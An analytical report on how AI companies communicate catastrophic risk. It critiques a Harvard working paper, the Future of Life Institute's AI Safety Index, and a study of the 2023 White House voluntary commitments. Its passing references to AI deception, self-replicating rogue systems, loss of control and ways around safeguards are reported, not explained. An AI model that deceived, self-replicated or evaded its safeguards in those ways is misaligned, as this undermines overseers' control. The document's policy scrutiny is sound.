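In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) tried to analyze more than individual words. They read 45 submissions closely, including 16 from large technology companies, and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify all 10,068. They told the model to identify the problem each comment was meant to address rather than rely on key phrases.

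For each response, the model chose a main and a secondary "worldview" from six:

- Accelerationist, for speed and little regulation
- Responsible AI Advocate, for fairness and accountability
- Open AI Innovator, for freely available models and data
- Safety Advocate, for preventing long-term and catastrophic risks
- Public Interest AI, for rights and public welfare
- National Security Hawk, for AI as a strategic asset

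The model discarded 485 responses as off-topic or too vague. Of the remaining 9,583, 16 came from the large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from what the researchers call civil society, a group that includes private individuals, universities and companies outside technology.

Carvão and colleagues concluded that the industry was divided. They classed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, and Microsoft and IBM as advocates of responsible AI. They found little support for safety in industry's submissions, with Anthropic the notable exception. Their close reading identified Anthropic's concern with safety, which Platformer's method missed because Anthropic had used the word "safety" only in names and titles.

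A company that presents catastrophic risk as a security problem can be labelled a National Security Hawk, and if its second label reflects some other topic, the results won't show its concern about catastrophe. The researchers instructed the model to choose National Security Hawk for any comment that "emphasizes American AI leadership in the context of international competition". Their examples included export controls, which Anthropic discussed at length. They also listed the word "containment" as typical of both Safety Advocates and National Security Hawks.

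In their close reading, Carvão and colleagues classify Anthropic as both a safety advocate and a hawk, and they quote its phrase about preventing "adversarial misuse and abuse" as part of the evidence for each. They also count Intel as a safety advocate, largely because it promoted security features built into computer hardware. Promoting such features has little to do with their own definition of a safety advocate, which is about catastrophic and long-term risk.

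The researchers checked the model by comparing its answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on about 99% of institution types and 85% of worldviews. They would have agreed on about 95% of institution types by guessing in the sample's proportions, because 97% of the responses the researchers kept came from civil society. The agreement on worldviews doesn't show that the answers were right, since both models could make the same mistake. The researchers say they refined their instructions after this comparison, but they don't report repeating it. They corrected a few errors by hand but give no rate of agreement between the model and human readers. They published the model's output, so others could measure that rate.

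The quotations are also worth checking against the original submissions. According to Carvão and colleagues, Anthropic warned that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime". In Anthropic's own copy of its submission, the theft could "significantly harm" that regime, so the quoted version makes the company sound more alarmed than it was.

### What the same companies told other readers

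OpenAI's submission to the White House got a 2. Its web page *How we think about safety and alignment* also dates from early 2025, and the June 2026 version of that page got a 3 for warning of an irrecoverable loss to humanity. If that wording was already there in early 2025, OpenAI was telling the public about a more severe danger than the one it described to the government.

Even two versions of the same message can differ in wording. OpenAI (2025) posted a summary of its submission on its website the day it sent the submission. In the submission, OpenAI calls for the freedom to "access and benefit from AGI", but in the summary it calls for the freedom to benefit from "AI as it advances". The version for officials therefore gives a clearer sign that OpenAI expected to build human-level AI.

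Anthropic was more consistent about weapons. Its submission to the White House cited the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published ten days earlier, as the source of its finding on biological weapons, so officials and the public could read about the same problem at nearly the same time. Anthropic was much less open with the White House about loss of control. The submission has only the line about agentic models and nothing like the pessimistic scenario in *Core views on AI safety*.

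Google's case is less complete. In a report to the OECD, Google described warning levels for severe misuse of its models and for deceptive alignment. The report cites a document from February 2025, so Google wrote it that month or later. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), its submission to the White House, opens by calling AI's potential "nearly unlimited" and argues that developers shouldn't bear responsibility when customers misuse their models. The OECD had asked about risk management and the White House about American leadership, which probably explains much of the difference in tone.

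All of these texts are public, so none of this amounts to concealment, but a company's rate depends heavily on which of them a researcher puts in the corpus. Platformer's columnist compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, and a word count would have picked up mostly the palatable language around the message.

### Sincere or strategic

A high count shows how a company talks, but not why it talks that way. Critics of Anthropic think its warnings serve its business. One criticism is that the warnings are advertising, since a product dangerous enough to frighten governments must be powerful. Digital Today reports that Altman joked about Mythos in these terms on a podcast in April 2026, saying it was a surprising marketing strategy to announce that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on people. Another criticism is that Anthropic wants rules that it can afford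 to follow but smaller competitors can't.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called Amodei's arguments "ridiculous fearmongering" and said after the June ban that Amodei was reaping what he had sowed. But the ban also complicates the critics' case. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on customers around the world adopting their most advanced models. If the warnings were a plan to make money, they may have helped to close much of that market. This is only weak evidence of sincerity, because a cynical strategy can fail.

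It is also uncertain whether the warnings caused the ban. Evans (2026) noted in *28 June 2026*, an issue of his technology newsletter, that OpenAI faced the same restrictions when it released its own new models, though it had used the newspaper's terms about an eighth as often as Anthropic. That suggests officials were reacting to what the models could do, although they may have restricted Anthropic because of its language and then applied the precedent to OpenAI. Evans mocked Anthropic and safety activists for asking for restrictions for years and then objecting when they came. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, since someone can want regulation and still object to a sudden ban with no published process.

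David Sacks, who formerly oversaw AI policy at the White House, instead complained that Anthropic had played down trusted partners' reports of ways around its models' safeguards. If he is right, Anthropic, which had the high count, was understating a specific danger while warning at length about general ones. A dictionary count can't detect this because it only counts words that appear in the text.

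Defenders of the warnings reply that if talk of catastrophe were good for business, more companies would try it. Most large technology firms play the risk down or leave it out. Meta never used the word "safety" in its 2025 submission, and Carvão and colleagues found little support for safety in industry as a whole. This is some evidence against the claim that stoking fear helps sell AI in general. It is weaker evidence against the claim that it helps Anthropic, because a company can attract cautious customers and staff by sounding different from its competitors.

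They also point out that the founders were worried before they had anything to sell. Altman published a blog post on the threat from superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. These dates make it hard to believe that either man invented the concern for commercial reasons. They are weaker evidence of why a company repeats it now, and a founder's early beliefs are evidently a poor guide to his company's later vocabulary. Altman's early warning was as stark as anything in Amodei's essays, yet he and his company had the low count in 2026, when he was also making fun of a competitor's warnings.

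Both explanations can be true of the same text. Dubach reads *The Adolescence of Technology* both as the work of someone who believes his company has a civilizational mission and as the language of a company presenting itself as the leading developer of the democratic world. Critics can also disagree with Amodei without deciding which explanation applies. Sacks was objecting to the policy when he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. The journalist Kahn (2026) replied to him about the policy in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, arguing that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

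To help separate belief from strategy, a researcher could plot the count week by week against model launches, test results and votes on legislation. Warnings would look like marketing if they rose with each launch and fell when a strict bill came to a vote, and more like belief if they followed bad test results, including those for the company's own models. The researcher could also record whose models each warning is about. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI described specific dangers in DeepSeek's models and only general ones in advanced models like its own, while Anthropic reported troubling results for both DeepSeek's model and Claude.

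A company's requests are another clue. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chips for China, which would hold back its competitors, and that request fits either explanation. Anthropic was also willing to accept mandatory tests that would apply to itself. This is harder to explain as self-interest, though a company that already runs such tests gives up less by accepting them.

Warnings to an unwelcoming audience are also informative, because companies gain less from making them. Anthropic's 2025 submission is mixed evidence by that standard. Anthropic told an administration impatient with talk of safety that its newest product was getting better at helping people make biological weapons, but it did not mention the possibility of losing control of AI. The most direct evidence would be what Anthropic's leaders tell one another in private. If they give one another the same estimates of danger that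 they give the public, the charge of fearmongering fails, even if the warnings also help sell the product.

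## Expert grades: the Future of Life Institute's index

A word count treats every match alike, but experts can distinguish vague statements from well-argued ones. Seven specialists graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition of a twice-yearly report, using evidence that the institute's staff had collected. The institute works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. One of the index's 37 indicators covers what companies and their leaders say publicly about catastrophe.

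### The extreme-risk indicator

The "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement" indicator measures whether companies and their leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and whether they raise the subject themselves, using evidence and analysis. The criteria are the frequency, specificity and prominence of their statements. The Future of Life Institute doesn't define these terms further or say how frequent the statements should be. On a natural reading, one podcast remark a year would do badly on frequency, "AI could go wrong" on specificity, and a warning in a footnote on prominence.

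"Catastrophic outcomes" here include existential risks, mass casualties and "societal-scale disruption". The last phrase makes the indicator broader than California's SB 53. The institute's staff list a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI may eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. They also list a DeepSeek researcher's fear that the end of work will shake society. Neither would count as a catastrophe under SB 53, which requires deaths, serious injuries or property damage.

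Official blog posts, testimony, leaders' public remarks and signed statements count as evidence. Technical safety papers, model cards and formal safety frameworks don't, because other indicators cover them. The rule is sensible, since it separates what a company tells the public from what it writes for specialists and regulators.

The staff haven't always followed it. In December 2025, the only new evidence the Future of Life Institute listed for Google DeepMind was two revisions to the company's safety framework. In July 2026, the first new item listed for Meta was also a safety framework.

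### From evidence to a letter grade

The staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. They sorted the results into grading sheets for six domains, such as Risk Assessment and Information Sharing, with an entry for each company under each indicator. The seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in each of their assigned domains. They could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked.

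Each letter has a number, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. The rest is averaging:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades in that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic domain scores of 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74. They average 2.67, which is a C+.

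The extreme-risk indicator is one of ten in Information Sharing, and reviewers don't score it separately. Their form has one space per company for a grade and one for comments. If a reviewer weights all ten indicators equally and a company improves from an F to an A on extreme risk alone, that reviewer's domain grade rises by 4.0 / 10 = 0.4, about one step on the letter scale. If every reviewer does the same, the company's overall score rises by 0.4 / 6, or about 0.07, which could leave its ranking almost unchanged.

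Small differences in score can change a letter grade. The Future of Life Institute appears to round scores down to the nearest grade, so OpenAI's 2.31 earned a C+ in December. In July OpenAI scored 2.28, which the institute lists as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Rounding down would give a C, but a fall of 0.03 is too small to mean much.

### Grades for Information Sharing

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
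|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Meta | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D |
| xAI | C | D |
| DeepSeek | C- | D- |
| Mistral | not included | D- |

Of the other nine indicators, two concern technical documents: the standing instructions a company gives its model, and its description of how the model should behave. Five record whether the company took part in voluntary schemes, including the institute's own survey. The last two cover incident reporting and engagement with policy.

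The grading scale covers advocacy as well as disclosure. An A requires detailed, verifiable disclosures, full cooperation with outside evaluators, and public support for stronger safety standards. A D is for a company that rarely discloses anything meaningful and whose messaging "downplays risks or discourages stronger oversight". A company that published everything it knew but lobbied against every safety bill would therefore not meet the standard for an A.

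These grades therefore do not rank companies by how candid they are about catastrophe. Anthropic's grade fell between editions even though its chief executive's warnings became sharper. xAI got a D although its chief executive, Elon Musk, told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". Alibaba Cloud's grade fell from a D+ to a D although both editions had the same one-sentence entry for extreme risk, reporting that the company and its leaders rarely discuss the subject.

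### Companies and their leaders

The index gives each company one entry and one grade, but the entry mixes official statements with leaders' remarks. Readers can score the two separately on the 0–4 scale used earlier in this text, where 1 means a statement mentions unspecified risks, 3 means it names extinction or loss of control, and 4 means it also gives a probability or evidence.

The table gives the highest code that any quotation or signature in the July 2026 sheet would receive. It leaves out safety frameworks and anything a leader said before joining the company. The codes are again one reader's judgement.

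| Company | Its own statements | Leader | Leader's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Dario Amodei | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | Sam Altman | 3 up to 2023, 1 since 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | none quoted | Demis Hassabis | 3 |
| Google | none quoted | Sundar Pichai | 1 |
| Meta | none quoted | Mark Zuckerberg | 2 |
| xAI | none quoted | Elon Musk | 3 |

The two Google rows cover executives who talk about risk differently, but the company receives a single grade, a B-. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that it is unclear "how controllable" superintelligence will be, and has called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Pichai, who runs Google, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out, and in 2026 he talked about the digital divide and changes to the workforce. The Future of Life Institute notes this contrast, but a reader can't tell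 whose remarks earned the grade.

The institute reports that xAI's corporate communications contain nothing about extreme risks, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, has discussed them publicly. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, told senators in 2023 that there was some chance it would kill everyone, and in 2024 put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%. The 2024 remark gives a probability but no definite outcome, so it doesn't earn a 4.

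Amodei gets a 3 for signing the 2023 extinction statement. The institute also attributes to him an estimate of roughly 25% for catastrophic outcomes, which a coder would score as a 4 if they took "catastrophic" to include loss of human control. Anthropic's 1 is too low. It is based on a statement on the company's website about "human progress, not peril", because the staff didn't quote *Core views on AI safety*, the Anthropic page that earned a 3 earlier.

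There is less material to code outside the United States. The Chinese company Z.ai doesn't discuss extreme risks in its corporate communications, but its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder rarely speaks in public. According to a Reuters report that the institute cites, the Chinese government told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is poor evidence of what he thinks.

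### Changes between the editions

The definition of the extreme-risk indicator is the same in both editions, so the entries can be compared directly.

Sam Altman has the longest record. He said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". He urged the US Senate in 2023 to license AI developers, but told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". At a summit in India in 2026, he said that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms".

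The Future of Life Institute summarises this as Altman becoming "slightly more optimistic", which understates the change in his policy advice. His company moved the other way. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". In 2026 it proposed that governments help prepare "containment playbooks" for rogue AI systems that copy themselves and can't easily be recalled. A measure based only on Altman's speeches would have shown OpenAI saying less about catastrophe, even though it was writing more about it in official documents.

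The cut-off date also affects the result. On 8 June 2026, five days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, Altman and a colleague published a plan in which OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. The sheets that the reviewers received on 3 June therefore didn't include the plan. The institute mentions it in its introduction, with the caveat that such a pause would depend on competitors in several countries stopping too.

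Meta's improvement is less convincing. In December the Future of Life Institute reported that Meta and its leaders "rarely address extreme risks". By July it saw "increasing emphasis on catastrophic risks" after a change of leadership. It gave three kinds of evidence:

- a new safety framework, which the indicator's own rules exclude
- a paper on rogue actors using AI to make bioweapons, which Alexandr Wang co-wrote before he became Meta's chief AI officer
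- later remarks by Wang, who said that customers would expect Meta to build personal AI responsibly and that people should "take superintelligence seriously"

Wang's later remarks don't name any catastrophe. The staff also removed the quotations from Yann LeCun, who had called fears of existential risk "complete B.S.", because he had left the company. That is reasonable, but it makes it hard to justify counting what Wang, his successor in influence, said before he arrived. Meta may well be taking the subject more seriously, and its framework is some evidence of that, but the public statements on the sheet don't show it.

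Anthropic's warnings became more specific. The only new item in December was the mild line about progress and peril. In July the staff added Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. They contrasted this with the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development unilaterally, and concluded that conviction and commitment had "begun to move in opposite directions".

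That conclusion is fair, but it concerns conduct rather than disclosure, since a company that weakens a promise in public has disclosed the change. If reviewers lowered Anthropic's Information Sharing grade for this, they penalised its conduct in a domain meant for communication, and probably did so twice, because Safety Frameworks is a separate domain.

Another advantage of specific warnings, which the indicator does not account for, is that people can check them later. In July 2023 Amodei warned Congress that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026, but the staff still list the warning as evidence of openness without discussing whether it proved correct.

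### What companies ask of lawmakers

A separate indicator, "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", covers companies' attempts to shape safety laws. Evidence includes public statements, testimony, responses to consultations, help with drafting standards, and membership of trade associations that lobby.

Anthropic has the most supportive record in the July edition. It endorsed California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits, and gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. But it didn't consistently favour state laws. It raised concerns about SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, before Amodei cautiously supported the bill, and has said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones.

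OpenAI's record is mixed. It opposed SB 1047 and supported federal rules that would override state AI laws, but endorsed the Illinois bill. Its co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a political group that opposes "burdensome regulation" and has raised more than $125 million. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any such group, but the reviewers apparently still counted the connection against it. That is understandable when a co-founder is involved, but it holds the company responsible for what he does outside it.

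The evidence on Illinois is weaker for Google and Meta. The staff list only the opposition of a trade association that both companies belong to. Members don't always agree with their association, but companies can also use one to oppose a bill without doing so under their own names. Both companies opposed SB 1047 more directly. xAI took no public position on most of the laws, and the staff credit it with Musk's personal support for SB 1047.

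The Future of Life Institute concludes from this record and from commercial conduct that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It adds that stated commitments are therefore an unreliable guide to safety practice.

The evidence that a company says one thing and does another is strongest for Google. Hassabis says that AI risk needs to be taken as seriously as climate change, while Google opposed SB 1047 and belongs to associations that opposed SB 53 and SB 315. But Hassabis doesn't run Google, so this may instead be a disagreement between two executives. At xAI, the problem is mostly what the company doesn't say or do. Reviewers saw a gap between Musk's statements and the company's own statements and actions. The institute also describes the three leaders' messaging as "reassuring", which is a poor description of Musk's.

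The institute didn't measure the gap between rhetoric and behaviour. It has no score for either, and it doesn't publish a list of promises matched with the actions that broke them. It also leaves Anthropic out of the finding, even though it describes the company's warnings and commitments as moving in opposite directions. Reviewers may have thought that Anthropic's support for regulation made up for this, but the institute doesn't explain the choice in its report. The finding is a plausible expert judgement, and a later researcher could test it by comparing each leader's statements with their company's position on each bill.

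### How far to trust the grades

The institute is not neutral about the risk it asks companies to discuss. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In December 2025 it added endorsement of that statement as an indicator. Another indicator records whether companies answered its survey, so two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing reward cooperation with the institute.

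There is some reason to include the survey, because companies that answer it do disclose more. There is much less reason to include the superintelligence statement. A company could publish every danger it knows of and still think a ban unwise, so its refusal to sign is not evidence of how open it has been. The staff also count signatures from ordinary employees, such as six at Anthropic and four at OpenAI, which are little evidence of either company's position.

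No company seems to have received a good grade because of these indicators. Z.ai answered the survey and was the only company whose chief executive signed the statement, yet it fell from a C- to a D. The effect may have been stronger for xAI, which answered the survey for the December edition but not for the July one. Its grade fell from 2.20 to a D, a drop of at least 0.9 if scores round down. With equal weights, going from an A to an F on the survey alone would lower the grade by only 0.4, so reviewers must have changed their minds about something else or given the survey unusual weight.

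At least two of the reviewers have taken public positions on AI risk or regulation. David Krueger initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and the institute's staff list signatures on it as evidence for four of the nine companies. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and there is no suggestion that either has a financial one. A panel with fewer campaigners would make the grades more persuasive to companies that disagree, though people who know this subject well usually have strong opinions about it, and a panel of sceptics would have its own bias.

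The bigger problem is that individual grades are confidential. If four reviewers all give one company a B and give another two As and two Cs, both companies average 3.0, and readers of the index can't tell that the panel was sharply divided about the second. The institute publishes no measure of agreement and doesn't say how many people graded each domain. It required at least three graders per domain in December but didn't repeat that rule in July.

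With so few graders, a company's grade can change just because the panel did. Two of the eight December reviewers had left by July, and one new reviewer had joined. If one of four reviewers gives a company a B and is replaced by someone who gives it a D, the company's average falls by 0.5 grade points even if the company has done nothing. Changes in the panel may help explain why Google DeepMind rose from a C to a B- while the written findings criticised it as "largely uncooperative on policy". Confidentiality may let academics grade a powerful company more honestly, because the company can't identify them. The institute could keep that benefit by publishing the individual grades without names.

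The sheets are also a poor basis for judging frequency, the first of the indicator's three criteria. The staff say they used consistent search protocols, but they don't publish the protocols or say how many speeches and posts they searched. Ten alarming quotations could come from a leader who often talks about the risks or from one who rarely does but has given a thousand interviews. Each entry also tends to open with the staff's verdict, such as "regularly and pro-actively communicate extreme risks", so reviewers read a conclusion before the evidence. The sheets also contain small errors, such as dating Hassabis's comparison with climate change to 2024 when the linked Guardian article is from October 2023.

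The reviewers' summary doesn't always match the sheets. Staff recorded "no public stance" for OpenAI on SB 53, while the reviewers criticise the company for opposing it. The discrepancy probably comes from a letter, also on the sheet, in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align with federal rules rather than add his own requirements. A reviewer could reasonably call that opposition, but the sheet and the summary should have classified it the same way.

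Outsiders can find these problems only because the Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence for each company, with links to most of the sources. The Financial Times count, as reported by Digital Today, didn't include a similar list of evidence. The institute admits it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true.

The absolute grading standards also help, because a company can't earn a better grade just because its competitors get worse, and reviewers could in principle fail everyone. But terms such as "clear information" and "limited or curated" information leave a lot to each reviewer's judgement. The stability of the indicators between the two latest editions is a firmer advantage. The institute kept all 35 of the December indicators and added two, both in the Current Harms domain, so Information Sharing covers the same ten subjects in both editions.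 Comparisons with earlier editions are less reliable, because three of those ten were new in December.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French company that joined the index in July 2026, finished last overall with 0.33. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, disputes the idea behind the extreme-risk indicator. In an interview with Le Monde in February 2026, he said that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". He sees AI's influence on how people think and vote as the biggest danger in the near future. He believes some large companies exaggerate existential risk to win regulations that would shut out smaller competitors.

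If he is right, the indicator rewards companies for misleading the public. It gives credit for recognising catastrophic harm and for discussing it often and prominently, so a company that had carefully studied the danger and concluded it was negligible would score badly. The 0–4 scale would reward that company for publishing its reasons.

Mensch's claim about motives fits some companies much better than others. As he would predict, Anthropic warns loudly and spends money to support regulation. But Google and Meta, which are far larger than Mistral, have lobbied against safety laws, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in the year after Altman signed the extinction statement. If the warnings were meant to bring about regulation, several of the companies best able to afford compliance have been working against that goal.

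His argument about evidence is also weaker. In an earlier interview, he said there was little scientific support for claims about existential risk, including the claim that language models can help people make bioweapons. Test results that Anthropic reported to the White House in 2025 suggest the models can help with parts of that work. Those results don't show that AI threatens human survival, but a company that dismisses the whole subject now has to address specific findings.

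The index could accommodate sceptical companies by grading their candour separately from their views on the risk. Reviewers would first record whether a company thinks catastrophe is likely, then grade how specific its reasons are and how open it is about the evidence against them. Mistral would probably still get a low grade, but for its reasoning rather than its conclusion, because the remarks on its sheet contain more accusation than analysis.

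## Checking companies against their pledges to governments

Evaluators can use companies' pledges to governments as the standards for grading them, whereas the Future of Life Institute uses its own. Companies have already accepted the standards in their pledges, so one with a low score can't easily object that its critics chose the wrong test. AI developers made such pledges to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026.

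Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the 2023 pledges. OpenAI came first with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%.

### From eight pledges to 30 criteria

Each company made essentially the same eight promises, including to red-team its models (attack them to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards), share information about risks with governments and other companies, and protect model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. The White House set out the promises in three pages and created no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

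Wang and colleagues split the promises into 30 indicators, each using the pledge's own words, and wrote a criterion for each. A company got 1 point if its published documents met the criterion, and 0 if they fell short or the researchers found nothing relevant. For example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" in the pledge. To earn that point, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had the resources or authority to deal with risks.

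The researchers gathered evidence up to 31 December 2024. They read each company's main documents, such as system cards, policies and blog posts, then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for more evidence about each company on each indicator. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score. They searched for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023. The first companies signed in July 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing before it made any pledge.

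Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations, with a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers call this "substantial agreement", but they didn't correct it for chance. If both coders awarded points in about 53% of cases, the rate in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Kappa would then be (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

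The team also refined its criteria as disagreements came up, and it doesn't report repeating the independent scoring under the final criteria. It did publish a justification for every score, so readers can look for doubtful ones.

### The scores

A company's total is its number of points divided by 30. The table groups the companies by when they signed.

| Signed | Companies | Average |
|---|---|---|
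| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

These figures come from the researchers' full score sheet. Their text puts Palantir and Scale AI at 37%.

Every indicator counts equally, so a pledge that the researchers split into many indicators weighs more than one they split into few. For example, public reporting is worth seven points, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws are worth two. If each of the eight pledges counted equally, Microsoft would overtake Google, by 74% to 72%.

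| Pledge | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The high score for watermarking is partly due to the scoring rules. The pledge covers sound and images, and half the companies had no flagship model that produced either, so the researchers gave each of them the full four points by default. Four points out of 30 is 13%, the same as Apple's total. A company whose models produce only text could therefore have published nothing and tied with Apple, which does make image models and got no points for watermarking them. The eight companies with sound or image models still averaged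 about 84% for watermarking, the highest average for any pledge.

Companies scored lowest on security of model weights, but the paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir's score. The researchers gave it full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models, but their summary lists it among 11 companies that scored zero. Counting Palantir as zero lowers the average to 17%. Excluding it would make more sense, since a company can't be judged on a pledge to secure model weights it doesn't have.

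### How OpenAI won and lost points

OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, including one for the range of dangers its red-teamers covered. To earn that point, a company had to cover every danger listed in the pledge: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools and other systems, its ability to copy itself, and societal harms such as bias. OpenAI earned it because the system card for o1, its flagship model at the time, covered them all. Amazon didn't earn it, because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Anthropic was the only other company to earn it, although the researchers' justification mentions only national security, weapons, and trust and safety.

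The companies had promised to help citizens understand "the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology". Wang and colleagues gave a point only for a sustained programme covering all four, and none of the 16 companies earned it. OpenAI, for example, had launched a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund with Microsoft for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. It did not get the point because the fund's description mentioned a better understanding of AI's capabilities but not of its nature, limitations or impact.

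That is a strict reading, since people who learn what AI can do presumably also learn something about what it can't do. Under a looser reading, the coders would have had to guess what the fund's projects taught.

The refusal to give OpenAI the point for reporting limitations is harder to defend. To earn it, a company had to document limitations specific to its own model. The researchers accepted that o1's system card described a number of safety challenges, but objected that it gave no "comprehensive description" of the model's limitations. Yet they gave Stability AI the same point for a model card that, in their words, "describes some limitations".

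OpenAI finished only one point ahead of Anthropic, so a single judgement of this kind can decide who comes first. OpenAI got a point for describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic described similar tools but got no point because it didn't say specifically that they restricted access to weights. Adding that statement to its website might have produced a tie.

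### A kept promise or a published one

Salesforce reported that it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but it got zero for internal red-teaming because it didn't say whether they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. The exercises may have covered all three. Salesforce had pledged to do the testing but had not promised to publish the details.

The same problem affects most of the rubric. A company that keeps a promise in private scores zero, just like one that breaks it. Some companies have good reason to withhold details, because a full account of how they protect their model weights could help someone steal them. The low average for weight security shows that companies disclose little about it, but is only weak evidence that they protect their weights badly.

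Companies can also earn full marks for a promise without showing that they kept it in practice. OpenAI and Amazon each got points for sharing information because they belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association through which members can exchange it. The coders didn't require evidence that either company had shared anything with other members. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit positive steps even when a company did the opposite elsewhere.

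The pledge on public reporting is the only one that companies keep by disclosing information. One of its seven indicators measures whether a company has published tests for severe dangers, such as help with weapons, rather than only for bias and rude language. Five of the 16 companies had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nvidia had published safety tests, but none on weapons. The pledge lets companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke it. For studying catastrophic risk, this indicator is more useful than the total score, which also includes points for watermarks and free courses in AI skills.

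Researchers could ask the companies directly. MIT Technology Review did so on the first anniversary of the pledges and, according to Wang and colleagues, got brief replies from six of the first seven signatories. The magazine reached broadly similar conclusions to Wang and colleagues, finding more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing.

Anthropic has gone further than a brief reply and keeps a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments. Such a page is still the company's own account, which may leave out details needed to check it. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish such a report six months after making a pledge, with evidence that outsiders can verify.

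### Vague words and different dates

The wording of the pledges caused many of the coders' disagreements. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information and to advance privacy, without saying how far or by what means. Wang and colleagues awarded points on these pledges for what they considered the minimum defensible step. A stricter team could have given much lower scores from the same documents.

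The rubric didn't always follow the wording of the pledges, even where it was clear. The companies promised either to set up rewards for people who report flaws or to include AI systems in their existing reward schemes. The researchers scored each option as a separate indicator, so a company that kept its promise by doing only one scored 50%. Five companies did one and three did both, which gives the reported average of 34%. If the rubric had accepted either option, half the companies would have scored 100%.

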